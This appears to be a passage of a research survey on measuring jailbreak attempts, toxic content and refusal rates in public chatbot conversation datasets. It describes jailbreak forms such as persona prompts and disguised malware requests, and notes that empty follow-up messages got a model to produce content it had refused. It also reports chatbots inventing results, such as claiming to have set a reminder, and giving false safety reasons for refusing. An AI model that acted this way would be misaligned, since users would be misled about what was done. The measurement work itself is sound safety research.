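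This distinction excludes many prompts that others call jailbreaks. The researchers re-examined 2,674 distinct prompts that the creators of JailbreakHub, a collection taken largely from online forums, had labelled as jailbreaks. Only 938 (35%) contained a universal jailbreak. Many of the rest were long role-play scenarios that were designed to produce explicit content and couldn't be reused for another purpose. Others were harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless prompts, or instructions to the reader on how to use a prompt.

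Piet and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks in about 19,700 WildChat prompts that they wanted to use as harmless examples. They sent each prompt to Mistral, an open model, and ran OpenAI's filter on the replies. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose replies the filter flagged and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of all the prompts.

The 0.27% figure is surprisingly low. If the seven known prompts made up 0.60% of WildChat's turns, a random sample of this size should have contained about 118 copies of those seven alone. The search method explains at least part of the shortfall, because it misses any jailbreak that failed on Mistral or came with a harmless question. Removing duplicates or sampling from WildChat's filtered version would also lower the count. The figure should therefore be treated as another minimum.

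### Any flagged user message

Zheng and colleagues present a table of "jailbreak conversations" in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They count a conversation as an "attempt" if OpenAI's filter flagged at least one user message. The shares below are calculated from their counts for seven models.

| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 | 22.8% |
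| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 | 4.9% |
| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 | 3.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 | 3.2% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 | 2.3% |

For the seven models together, the rate is 4.4%. Leaving out Vicuna-33B, which had only 5% of these conversations, lowers it to 3.4%.

The attempt rate seems to measure mainly how many people wanted content that the filter flags, rather than how many tried to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. People who want erotica, for example, have good reason to choose a model that will write it. This would explain why Vicuna-33B, which had few safeguards, has the highest rate, while Llama-2-13B-chat, one of the hardest models to jailbreak in tests by Zheng and colleagues, has one of the lowest.

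Other evidence supports this. In English conversations where users of the site chatted with a single model, Kireyev found that 34% of opening messages to Vicuna-33B had a moderation score above 0.01, compared with 10% for Vicuna-13B. Replies in the same conversation can't explain the difference, because these are opening messages.

A few heavy users or a script could also have produced the gap. Removing about 6,300 flagged conversations would bring Vicuna-33B's rate down to that of Vicuna-13B. One person would struggle to type that many by hand, but a script could easily produce them, and Zheng and colleagues note that their table includes duplicate and similar prompts. One person can noticeably affect such data even without clear signs of a script. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025), which studies when language models choose to end a conversation, found 728 conversations about one crude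 joke in its real-world data, probably all from a single user.

The differences among the other six models are smaller but not all due to chance. GPT-4's rate is more than twice that of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the margins of error are well under one percentage point if conversations are independent. Both models came from the same company and had the same usage policies. Perhaps more people wanted to test the limits of the stronger model, but the flags alone don't show whether a request was a test or an ordinary request for forbidden content.

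### Toxic conversations regardless of intent

Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that leads to harmful, toxic or inappropriate content, "regardless of user intent". They argue that intent is hard to measure reliably in real conversations, and that the potential for harm depends on what the chatbot writes.

Their working rule is different. It sorts conversations by whether the toxicity score passes 0.5 on each side:

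- If the user's side and the chatbot's side are both toxic, the conversation is a successful jailbreak.
- If only the user's side is toxic, it is an unsuccessful jailbreak.
- Everything else is normal.

The researchers counted 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks among 2,224,629 conversations, a total of 110,229, or 5.0%. But the unsuccessful ones, two thirds of that total, produced no toxic reply, so they aren't jailbreaks under the researchers' original definition. Only the successful ones, 1.6% of all conversations, fit both the definition and the rule. A conversation in which an innocent question got a toxic answer is a jailbreak under the definition but normal under the rule. In practice, the 5.0% is the share of conversations with a toxic user message, so it is very similar to the "attempt" rate of Zheng and colleagues.

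The conversations come from six datasets, with 89% from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Most of the rest are from ShareGPT and a crowdsourced collection. Two small datasets, with a total of 78,449 conversations, come from events at the hacking conference DEF CON, where participants may have been trying to break the models.

The DEF CON data could matter more than its size suggests. The jailbreak rate in the other four datasets would be 1.5% if every DEF CON conversation counted as a jailbreak, and 5.1% if none did. The true rate is probably closer to 5.1%, because Creo and colleagues read a sample from the DEF CON sets and ShareGPT and found that most conversations weren't jailbreak attempts. Many participants were asking general knowledge questions or trying out the system.

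Creo and colleagues also used different tools to score different datasets, with OpenAI's scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M and Detoxify's for most of the rest, but applied the same cut-off of 0.5. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing in both tools, so part of any difference between the datasets would come from the tools.

The loose definition also weakens the study's main finding that real-world jailbreaks are no more complex than ordinary conversations. The researchers compared successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations on 12 measures, including length, vocabulary and how far software could compress the text. Only three of the 36 comparisons showed more than a negligible difference. But if most of the "jailbreaks" are plain requests for erotica or insults, there is little reason to expect them to be complex. The three exceptions all involve successful jailbreaks,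 which were longer than normal conversations, had less varied vocabulary and scored lower on the compression measure. This pattern would appear if the group included some long, repetitive jailbreak prompts among many plain requests. A proper test of the claim would compare messages that contain a trick with messages that don't.

### Four messages under five rules

Four invented messages make the differences clearer:

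- A user asks directly for an explicit story about two adults.
- A user pastes in a well-known prompt that tells the chatbot to play a character without rules, then asks for the capital of Australia.
- A user hides a request for malware inside a new and politely worded scenario.
- A user calls the chatbot a stupid piece of garbage.

| Rule | Plain request for erotica | Known persona prompt, harmless question | New trick, request for malware | Insult |
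|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven known prompts (Zhao and colleagues) | No | Yes, if it is one of the seven | No | No |
| Trickery seen by annotators (Lin and colleagues) | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Universal jailbreak (Piet and colleagues) | No | Yes | Only if the trick is reusable | No |
| Flagged user message (Zheng and colleagues) | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Often |
| Toxic user message (Creo and colleagues) | If the wording is explicit | Rarely | Rarely | Usually |

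The usual meaning of "jailbreak" covers the persona prompt and the malware request, but not the request for erotica or the insult. The two rules based on toxicity scores tend to give the opposite answers, because they count messages with explicit or abusive wording and miss most attempts to trick the chatbot.

The persona prompt is the hardest to classify because the user has clearly tried to remove the chatbot's restrictions but hasn't asked for anything harmful. Read strictly, ToxicChat's definition requires an attempt to obtain toxic content. But Lin and colleagues give a persona prompt of this kind as an example, so their annotators would probably have labelled it a jailbreak whatever question came next. Piet and colleagues would recognise the exploit if they read the message, though their search of WildChat would have missed it because they read only prompts that led to a flagged reply.

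Users may often paste in a persona prompt and ask something innocent to see whether it works before asking for what they really want. A company that wants to know how many people try to get past its safeguards should count such a message, but an estimate of how many people seek harmful content should exclude it, at least until the user asks for some.

Zheng and colleagues would miss the malware request even if the user dropped the disguise, because OpenAI's filter had no category for malware in 2023. Lin and colleagues would count it as a jailbreak only if their annotators considered malware toxic. The annotators probably would, but this is not certain because their definition of toxicity comes from research on offensive language.

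The insult passes the toxicity rules because they don't depend on what the user wants. Someone who swears at a chatbot after a bad answer isn't asking for forbidden content. By Creo and colleagues' stated definition, the insult would be a jailbreak only if the chatbot insulted the user back, but their working rule counts it as an unsuccessful jailbreak even if the chatbot apologises.

### Whether jailbreaks caused most of the unsafe use

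In the abstracts of early WildChat drafts, which covered 570,000 and 650,000 conversations, Zhao and colleagues wrote that most of the potentially unsafe use came from users trying to jailbreak the model with prompts from online platforms. The published version from May 2024 omits this claim but keeps the counts of the seven prompts.

Those counts don't support the claim. At least one filter flagged about 178,000 user turns in the larger draft, or 10.82%. If each of the 9,845 occurrences of known prompts is one flagged turn, they make up only 5.5% of all flagged turns.

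This comparison makes the claim look slightly weaker than it is, because one jailbreak prompt can lead to a long series of flagged messages. Counting conversations avoids the problem. The filters flagged between 15% and 19% of conversations in the first large release. If the share was similar in the draft, it had roughly 98,000 to 124,000 flagged conversations. Even if every occurrence of the seven prompts was in a different flagged conversation, the prompts would appear in only 8% to 10% of those conversations. For online prompts to account for a majority, the rest would have to be at least four times as common as the seven most prominent ones combined.

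Two other studies also suggest that jailbreaks are a minority. Of the 1,200 WildChat prompts that produced a flagged reply in tests by Piet and colleagues, 54 (4.5%) contained a jailbreak. In ToxicChat, the number of messages labelled as jailbreaks is about a quarter of the number labelled toxic.

Neither comparison is exact. Mistral and Vicuna had weaker safeguards than ChatGPT, so users could often get toxic replies from them without a trick. Piet and colleagues also left out single-purpose jailbreaks, such as elaborate role-plays, which may be common in WildChat. Still, all the available figures are well below half, and the authors were probably right to drop the claim. Most people in these logs who wanted forbidden content seem to have asked for it directly.

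### Labels from language models

LLM judges could in principle apply the usual meaning of "jailbreak" to millions of messages. In 2026, Kireyev used one, GPT-5.4-mini, for the narrower purpose of studying what users do after a refusal. It sorted users' second messages into six categories, one of which covers jailbreaks and escalation, including persona play, manipulation and threats.

The judge put 20% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal in this category, compared with 6.5% of those that followed an answer. The sample consisted of 3,046 messages after refusals and 2,000 after answers, from English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

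These percentages are much higher than the 1.75% in ToxicChat, but they measure a different group. Kireyev included only conversations whose opening message had a raised moderation score and whose user sent a second message. The 20% is therefore the share of persistent users with risky requests who turned to such tactics, and can't be used as a rate for all conversations. The comparison between the two groups suggests that refusals prompt some users to try a jailbreak, though people who get refused may also already be more inclined to use tricks.

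It is hard for a judge to distinguish a jailbreak from a second try. In the same sample, 58% of the messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. A user who adds that the answer is for a novel may be giving honest context or inventing an excuse, and the text often looks the same either way. Moving a fifth of these messages into the jailbreak category would raise its share from 20% to about 32%.

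Some users got past refusals without writing anything. In Kireyev's sample of GPT-3.5-Turbo conversations from WildChat, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message made the model reply again, and in a spot check the model often produced the content it had just refused. An empty message would not count as a jailbreak under any of the five rules above.

Automatic filtering can also produce large collections of candidate jailbreaks. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) kept 7,873 single-turn prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat as adversarial after filtering. Such counts can't serve as rates unless someone checks how many of the prompts are real jailbreaks and how many jailbreaks the filters missed.

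False alarms are the biggest obstacle to an automatic count because jailbreaks are so rare. Piet and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a ready-made jailbreak detector, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts and missed 13.1% of jailbreaks. If 0.27% of messages were jailbreaks, as in their WildChat search, PromptGuard would catch about 47 of the 54 jailbreaks in 20,000 messages, but it would also flag about 199 harmless messages. The apparent jailbreak rate would be 1.2%, more than four times the true rate.

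Their own detector, which they retrained every week, did much better, catching 99.7% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. On the same 20,000 messages, it would flag about 74, including 20 by mistake. But the test consisted largely of 76 known exploits repeated with different payloads, so the detector would probably miss more of the tricks that users invent themselves.

For now, the most reliable way to identify jailbreaks is to have a detector flag possible ones and people decide which are real. With PromptGuard, people would read about 250 messages out of 20,000, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many jailbreaks it missed.

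## Conversations that users chose to share

A shared-link corpus contains only conversations that users chose to share, whereas WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ToxicChat come from services that logged conversations as they took place. Users decide whether to share after reading the reply, so conversations with impressive, funny or shocking answers are more likely to enter the data.

### How a conversation gets into a shared-link corpus

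ChatGPT shows users a preview before they create a link to a conversation, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A link from a personal account includes only the messages sent before it was created, unless the user updates it. Users can also share a single reply without the rest of the conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, so the request that led to it may be missing.

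OpenAI may also block a conversation from being shared when its automated tools detect problematic content, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Those tools include an internal version of the public filter that researchers use to measure toxicity. If OpenAI blocks many chats this way, shared ChatGPT conversations will lack much of what the public filter would have flagged.

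A collector then has to find the link. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses that matched each platform's share links. The AI Incident Database describes a researcher who used a similar method to recover 143,000 conversations with several companies' chatbots. *sharetrawl* also uses code repositories, forums, social media and public WeChat articles. A link that someone posts on Reddit is therefore much more likely to be collected than one sent to a friend.

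Some people probably didn't realise that strangers could find their links. For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 shared conversations in August 2025 that search engines had indexed and web archives had preserved. They judged that 8% of those they analysed put someone's privacy at risk by disclosing private data. People who think only a colleague will read a chat have less reason to hold back embarrassing material, so these collections may contain more of it than one would expect.

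The effect of selection on a rate depends on how much more or less likely a harmful conversation is to end up in the corpus than a harmless one. If p is the share of harmful conversations among all conversations, and k is that relative likelihood, then

share in the corpus = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If 5% of all conversations are harmful, and these are half as likely as harmless ones to enter the corpus, they will make up 2.6% of it. If they are twice as likely, they will make up 9.5%. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for any platform. It could be above or below 1, since people hide some harmful conversations and show off others.

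### Two descriptions of ShareGPT

ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. It appeared in December 2022, and people used it more than 4,500 times within a few days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022). ShareGPT also offered a public page for browsing the conversations and an interface that let software download them. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes about 90,000 conversations downloaded through this interface before it closed.

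Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's filter flagged 0.16% of ShareGPT's user turns and 0.28% of its chatbot turns. With 94,145 conversations averaging 3.51 turns, that is about 530 user messages and 925 replies. However, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who used a copy with exactly 94,145 entries, explain in *The Shifted and The Overlooked* that these are about 51,000 conversations cut into pieces to fit a length limit. The splitting doesn't affect a rate per turn, but it would distort a rate per conversation.

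These rates suggest that ShareGPT is very tame. But because the site's slogan mentions people's "wildest" conversations, Creo and colleagues group it with the two DEF CON collections as data from communities whose users may actively try to get around restrictions.

ShareGPT's slogan is weak evidence that users shared harmful conversations, because in December 2022 they may have found a chatbot that could write working code wild enough to show to friends. The content of ShareGPT fits this reading. Ouyang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the entries and found that 19.9% asked for help with coding and 21.3% for help with writing. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) compared random samples of 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT and WildChat. Explanations, information retrieval and code generation were much more common in ShareGPT, probably because of what users chose to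 share. The most common task in the WildChat sample was writing stories, and the researchers saw many examples of explicit sexual content in that category.

Most of the conversations that Creo and colleagues inspected were not jailbreak attempts, which also counts against their grouping. They suggest that the general knowledge questions they found were likely preparation for a later attempt, but they offer no evidence for this, and people often ask chatbots such questions.

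The low flag rate doesn't by itself show that jailbreaks are rare in ShareGPT, because OpenAI's filter flagged only 10.5% of the jailbreak prompts in ToxicChat. If the filter missed the same share on ShareGPT, and every user message it flagged there was a jailbreak, jailbreaks would make up about 1.5% of user messages. Even this generous estimate is slightly below the 1.75% that annotators found among first messages to the Vicuna demo, which wasn't known for attracting hackers. The filter's error rate could be different on ShareGPT, but the available evidence suggests that the collection is mostly ordinary use.

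The low rate is harder to explain. If ShareGPT's users had asked for the same things as WildChat's, an unflagged message would have to be about 40 times as likely as a flagged one to end up in the collection. User choice is unlikely to account for all of that difference. A block on OpenAI's own share button doesn't explain it, because ShareGPT was an independent extension. Differences between the users may explain part of it, since WildChat was anonymous and ShareGPT attracted early ChatGPT users willing to install a browser extension. Some copies of ShareGPT also had refusals removed, which could have removed harmful requests too.

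### ShareChat

ShareChat, which Yan and colleagues released in December 2025, has much higher rates of flagged content. Across its five platforms, OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of user turns and 3.2% of replies.

| Platform | Conversations | User turns flagged | Chatbot turns flagged | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 2.8% | 2.9% | May 2023 to August 2025 |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.3% | 1.8% | April 2023 to October 2025 |
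| Grok | 14,415 | 4.0% | 6.3% | December 2024 to October 2025 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 3.8% | 3.7% | April 2024 to September 2025 |
| Claude | 946 | 2.7% | 3.1% | Not recorded |

For ChatGPT alone, the rate for user turns is about 18 times the rate in ShareGPT, although people chose to share the conversations in both collections. Shared conversations therefore don't necessarily have a very low rate. The two measurements cover different periods and probably used different versions of OpenAI's filter, so differences between users may not explain the whole gap.

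Yan and colleagues stress that ShareChat is less toxic than earlier datasets. Its user turns are clearly less toxic than WildChat's, but it is doubtful that they are less toxic than LMSYS-Chat-1M's. The difference between ShareChat's 2.9% and the 3.08% that Yan and colleagues cite for LMSYS-Chat-1M is well within the margin of error of that small sample.

The ranking reverses when conversations are counted: OpenAI's filter flagged something in 9.4% of ShareChat's conversations, compared with 5.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's. One likely reason is that ShareChat's conversations are more than twice as long, averaging 4.62 turns. A newer filter with more categories could also have contributed.

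The ranking of the platforms also depends on the filter. OpenAI's filter flagged Grok's replies most often (6.3%), while Detoxify, with a cut-off of 0.1, flagged Claude's most often (6.4%, compared with 3.7% for Grok and 1.4% for ChatGPT).

Yan and colleagues warn that the Claude figures rest on a small sample. Detoxify flagged about 240 of Claude's replies, but only 4.8% of its conversations, at most 45, contained a flagged reply, so those conversations averaged more than five each. A few long, explicit role-plays could have put Claude at the top of the list.

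### What the judges found in *sharetrawl*

About 43% of the 244,484 conversations in *sharetrawl* are dated 2026 (for some, this is the date of collection), so it covers much newer chatbots than WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. It is not an independent check on ShareChat, because 31% of its links came from ShareChat's list.

The maintainers labelled nearly all of these conversations with a cascade of two LLM judges. A cheap model, GLM-5.3-flash, scored each conversation for harm and sent those scoring 5 or higher to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The stronger model gave each of these a score from 0 to 100 and a list of harm categories. The cascade flagged conversations with a second score of at least 50, which made up 14,998 of 243,997, or 6.15%.

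To estimate how many flags the cheaper judge missed, the maintainers gave 2,000 of the conversations it rejected to the stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which flagged one. Extrapolating to all 151,783 rejected conversations gives about 76 missed flags, or 429 at the upper end of the 95% range, so the rate would be at most 6.32%. This is good evidence that screening with the cheaper judge saved money and missed few conversations that Claude Opus 4.8 would have flagged. No people labelled the conversations, so the check can't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 was right.

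| Platform | Conversations scored | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80,196 | 10.37% |
| Kimi | 989 | 9.20% |
| DeepSeek | 1,100 | 8.73% |
| Claude | 7,847 | 7.31% |
| Qwen | 1,148 | 4.97% |
| ChatGPT | 114,008 | 4.13% |
| Manus | 2,122 | 4.05% |
| Gemini | 18,925 | 3.49% |
| Perplexity | 17,662 | 2.28% |

Grok supplies a third of the conversations and more than half of the flagged ones. The overall flagged rate is 6.15%, but it would be 4.1% without Grok and 4.5% if the platforms appeared in the same proportions as in ShareChat. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many Grok links the maintainers happened to find.

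The categories look very different from those in the older datasets. A conversation can belong to several, and the table lists the most common ones and a few others relevant to dangerous requests.

| Category | Conversations | Share of all scored |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 12,564 | 5.1% |
| Deception | 6,807 | 2.8% |
| Defamation | 4,057 | 1.7% |
| Hate and harassment | 2,424 | 1.0% |
| Privacy | 2,253 | 0.9% |
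| Sexual | 1,921 | 0.8% |
| Jailbreak | 1,173 | 0.5% |
| Illicit | 1,099 | 0.5% |
| Cyber | 483 | 0.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | 326 | 0.1% |

The labels misinformation, deception and defamation often describe the chatbot's reply rather than the user's request. If someone asks why a politician resigned and the chatbot invents a scandal, the conversation could get all three labels, even though the user asked for nothing harmful. Because the judges read both sides of the conversation and return one list, the labels don't distinguish this from a request for a fake news story, so the 6.15% is not a rate of harmful requests. False answers may also be especially common in shared conversations, since some people post them to complain and others because they believe them.

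If the category counts cover only flagged conversations, 84% of flagged conversations have the misinformation label. Excluding all conversations with that label would reduce the flagged share from 6.15% to 1.0%.

On the same assumption, sexual content accounts for about 13% of the flagged conversations, compared with 62% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and an even larger share of WildChat's flagged user turns. Users may have been less willing to share erotica, but the tools also differ. OpenAI's filter flags text for being sexually explicit, while a judge looking for harm may give a story about consenting adults a low score.

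The illicit, cyber and weapons categories are valuable because the older counts had nothing comparable. Together they cover 1,099 to 1,908 conversations (roughly 0.5% to 0.8% of the total), depending on how much they overlap. However, if the judges wrongly gave the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear label to one conversation in a thousand, those mistakes would account for 244 of the 326 conversations with that label.

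The count of 1,173 conversations labeled as jailbreaks is similarly uncertain. The dataset card doesn't define the category, so the count may include plain requests for forbidden content. It may also leave out many failed attempts, because a conversation in which the chatbot refuses contains little harm and could score below 50.

### Four tools on one collection

The maintainers of *sharetrawl* also ran four tools on single messages from users and chatbots.

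| Tool | When it flags a message | Messages flagged | Share of messages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Toxicity score of at least 0.5 | 1.69% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | The filter's own flag | 2.79% | 57.4% |
| Cascade of two LLM judges | The judges' own flag | 2.98% | 98.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Probability of "unsafe" of at least 0.9 | 4.80% | 79.9% |

The highest rate is 2.8 times the lowest, although the conversations come from the same collection. The most direct comparison is between Detoxify and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's safety classifier, because each scored 1,985,426 messages, presumably the same ones. The gap between them is smaller than it could be because Llama Guard's cut-off of 0.9 is demanding, and a lower one could only raise its 4.80% rate.

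OpenAI's filter had scored little more than half of the messages when the maintainers published these figures. It was working through the files in order, so some platforms are over-represented and the 2.79% could change. But its rate will probably stay between those of Detoxify and Llama Guard. The filter would have to flag only 0.2% of the remaining messages for its final rate to fall to Detoxify's 1.69%, and 7.5% of them for it to rise to Llama Guard's 4.80%.

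The message-level cascade used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of GLM-5.3-flash as its cheaper judge, and again used Claude Opus 4.8 as the stronger one. It flagged 2.98% of messages, while the whole-conversation version flagged 6.15% of conversations. Neither rate can be calculated from the other, partly because flagged messages can cluster in the same conversation. The conversation judges also rated how harmful the conversation was as a whole, so one harmful message was not necessarily enough for a flag.

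### Why the platforms can't be ranked by their users

A good part of the difference between Grok's higher platform rate and ChatGPT's comes from the chatbots' replies, though some Grok users may also want more harmful content. In ShareChat, OpenAI's filter flagged Grok's user turns 1.4 times as often as ChatGPT's, and its replies 2.2 times as often. The conversation rates in *sharetrawl* combine user turns and replies, so a chatbot that makes more false or offensive statements will have a higher rate even if its users ask for the same things.

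People also use the platforms for different purposes. Yan and colleagues classified 63% of requests on Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, as seeking information, compared with 34% on ChatGPT. A low rate of harmful requests on Perplexity may only reflect that few people use a search-based chatbot to write fiction.

ShareChat's Grok conversations begin in December 2024, while its ChatGPT conversations go back to May 2023 and cover several generations of models. Yan and colleagues caution that comparisons between platforms partly reflect these different periods.

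Finally, selection differs between platforms, so k in the formula above can differ too. Companies may block different conversations from being shared, and their users post links in different places. Mollaeefar and colleagues also describe how some links became harder to find after platforms tried to get shared conversations removed from search results. If 5% of conversations were harmful on each of two platforms, but harmful ones were half as likely as harmless ones to enter the corpus from one platform and twice as likely from the other, the measured rates would be 2.6% and 9.5%, which is roughly the gap between Perplexity and Grok.

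A fairer comparison would use only user messages from the same months and from links found in the same kind of place. *sharetrawl* records where the maintainers found the link for about 63% of the scored conversations, so researchers could try this comparison for the larger platforms. This would remove some of the distortion, but people who post Grok links on a forum may still have different reasons from people who post ChatGPT links there.

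## How often chatbots refused

Published refusal rates for real chatbot conversations range from about 2% to 68%. The low figures are for general traffic to recent models, and the highest is for one cautious 2023 model's replies to risky messages. The rates also depend on which replies researchers count as refusals.

### Four ways of not doing what the user asked

A chatbot can decline a request for safety reasons, say it can't do the task, answer with a warning, or change the subject. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how common most of these responses are in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two models' replies. The study covers 49,938 votes on single messages, for a total of 99,876 replies.

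| Type of reply | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 87.2% |
| Safety refusal | 2,655 | 2.7% |
| Statement of inability | 3,202 | 3.2% |
| Answer with a safety or ethical warning | 1,235 | 1.2% |
| Answer with a note about the model's limits | 5,730 | 5.7% |

The refusal rate is 2.7% if only safety refusals count. It rises to 5.9% if statements of inability also count, and to 12.8% if answers with a warning or note are included too.

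Some replies fit more than one category, so Pasch used rules to classify them. A reply that gives both a safety reason and a technical one counts as a safety refusal. A reply that declines the request but offers a legal alternative also counts as a refusal.

Other researchers define refusal differently. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines it as declining a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards, which excludes purely technical denials. Kireyev counts replies that cite safety, policy or capability. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* has the broadest definition of the three, since it also includes replies that deliberately steer the conversation away from what the user wanted.

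The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Beam "refuses or pivots" on 88.9% of harmful requests in the developer's safety tests. This figure includes changes of subject, so it can't be compared with a rate for refusals alone.

The right definition of a refusal depends on the purpose. Researchers need to count safety refusals alone to measure how strict a chatbot's safeguards are, but they should include statements of inability to measure how often users don't get what they asked for.

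### What phrase matching and LLM judges pick up

The simplest way to find refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I cannot". The main alternative is to use an LLM judge, whose results depend on the instructions it is given.

| Reply | Phrase matching | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Declines for safety reasons | Usually finds it, because the wording is often formulaic | Usually finds it |
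| States that it can't do the task | Finds it if the phrase is on the list | Depends on whether the instructions include inability |
| Apologises or warns, then answers | Often counts it by mistake | Can recognise the answer, but judges often disagree |
| Changes the subject | Usually misses it | Depends on whether the instructions include it |
| Pretends to have done the task | Misses it | Misses it unless the judge knows what the chatbot could do |

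In Pasch's hand-labelled sample, many replies that contained typical refusal phrases were not refusals. Pasch searched for wording such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model" and found about 6,700 pairs of replies in which at least one contained a listed phrase. Pasch then labelled both replies in 1,750 of these pairs. At least 1,750 of the 3,500 replies contained a phrase, but only about 1,218 were refusals. So at most 70% of the phrase matches were refusals, and the true share was probably lower. Many of the other matches were probably answers with a warning or note, which made up 24.6% of the sample.

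Pasch trained a classifier on these labels and used it to produce the rates for all 99,876 replies. The classifier matched 88% of the human labels in a test, but the test replies came from the same set of pairs selected by phrase. Ordinary answers are far more common in the full data, so the classifier has more chances to misclassify one as a refusal.

If the labelled pairs are typical, all 6,700 pairs together contain about 4,700 refusals, while the classifier found 5,857 in the full data. The extra 1,200 could be refusals with unusual wording or ordinary answers that were misclassified. They are only 1.2% of all replies, so the 5.9% figure is probably roughly right. The 12.8% figure is much less certain, because the same calculation gives about 3,300 answers with a warning or note, while the classifier found 6,965.

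Phrase matching can also miss most of the cases a researcher wants. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for WildChat users who seemed to expect something the chatbot couldn't do, such as opening a web page, running code or drawing a picture. The service exchanged only text with the models and gave them no tools. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, then reviewed the likely cases by hand and kept 450.

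A phrase search found that the chatbot said it couldn't do something in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). In the others, it often answered with a caveat, supplied a program instead of the result, or attempted the task without mentioning any limits. Sometimes it invented a result, as when a user asked for a reminder to make a phone call and the chatbot replied that it had set one.

Chatbots said they were unable to fulfill 62.9% of requests for pictures and other non-text output, but only 25.3% of requests that needed internet access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a text-only chatbot can make up a summary of a web page more easily than it can fake a picture.

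The researchers selected conversations with requests the chatbot was poorly equipped to handle, so the 30.7% is not a refusal rate for WildChat or even for its programming conversations. Their rules also excluded many cases in which the user seemed content to receive a program instead of a result, which made refusals more common among the rest. The search covered every reply in a conversation, so some matches may concern a different request.

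The reason a chatbot gives for refusing can also be wrong. In one of these conversations, the chatbot declined to collect data from a website, saying that doing so was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it actually couldn't collect the data because it had no internet access. Anyone sorting refusals by their stated reasons would count this one as a safety refusal.

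LLM judges avoid some of these problems. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that a judge detected refusals better than phrase matching when models edited or drafted posts. But the researchers also instructed the judge to count empty or garbled output as a refusal. They ran the judge twice on each reply and counted a refusal if either run found one, which gives a rate at least as high as either run alone would.

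Model judges also make mistakes that a person would not. When Pasch had GPT-4-turbo label the same 3,500 replies, its agreement with the human labels was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It sometimes labelled a refusal as a partial answer because the reply ended by offering other help, and it labelled some playful answers as refusals. Pasch reviewed 50 disagreements and sided with the human label in 49, but the human labels were Pasch's own, so this wasn't an independent check.

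### Refusal rates by model

Kireyev's study gives the most detailed refusal rates for LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. It covers 15 models and only English conversations. The table shows the samples Kireyev drew without favouring risky messages, where "risky" again means a score above 0.01 from OpenAI's filter. The last column is calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Dataset | Refusals among all labelled replies | Risky opening messages | Share of those refused |
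|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 21.8% | 2,365 | 68.0% |
| Claude-1 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | – | 759 | 49.4% |
| Claude-instant-1 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 13.2% | 404 | 45.8% |
| Koala-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10.1% | 2,431 | 36.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 10.1% | 579 | 33.9% |
| GPT-4 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 8.0% | 622 | 29.6% |
| Llama-13B, base version | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 11.8% | 5,040 | 24.3% |
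| Vicuna-13B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 9.5% | 2,207 | 24.3% |
| Vicuna-33B | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 6.3% | 7,754 | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat | 5.7% | 7,348 | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | WildChat | 4.2% | 5,822 | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat | 1.9% | 9,844 | 1.8% |

The overall rates are lower in WildChat, but these WildChat samples cover different models and a later period, August 2024 to July 2025.

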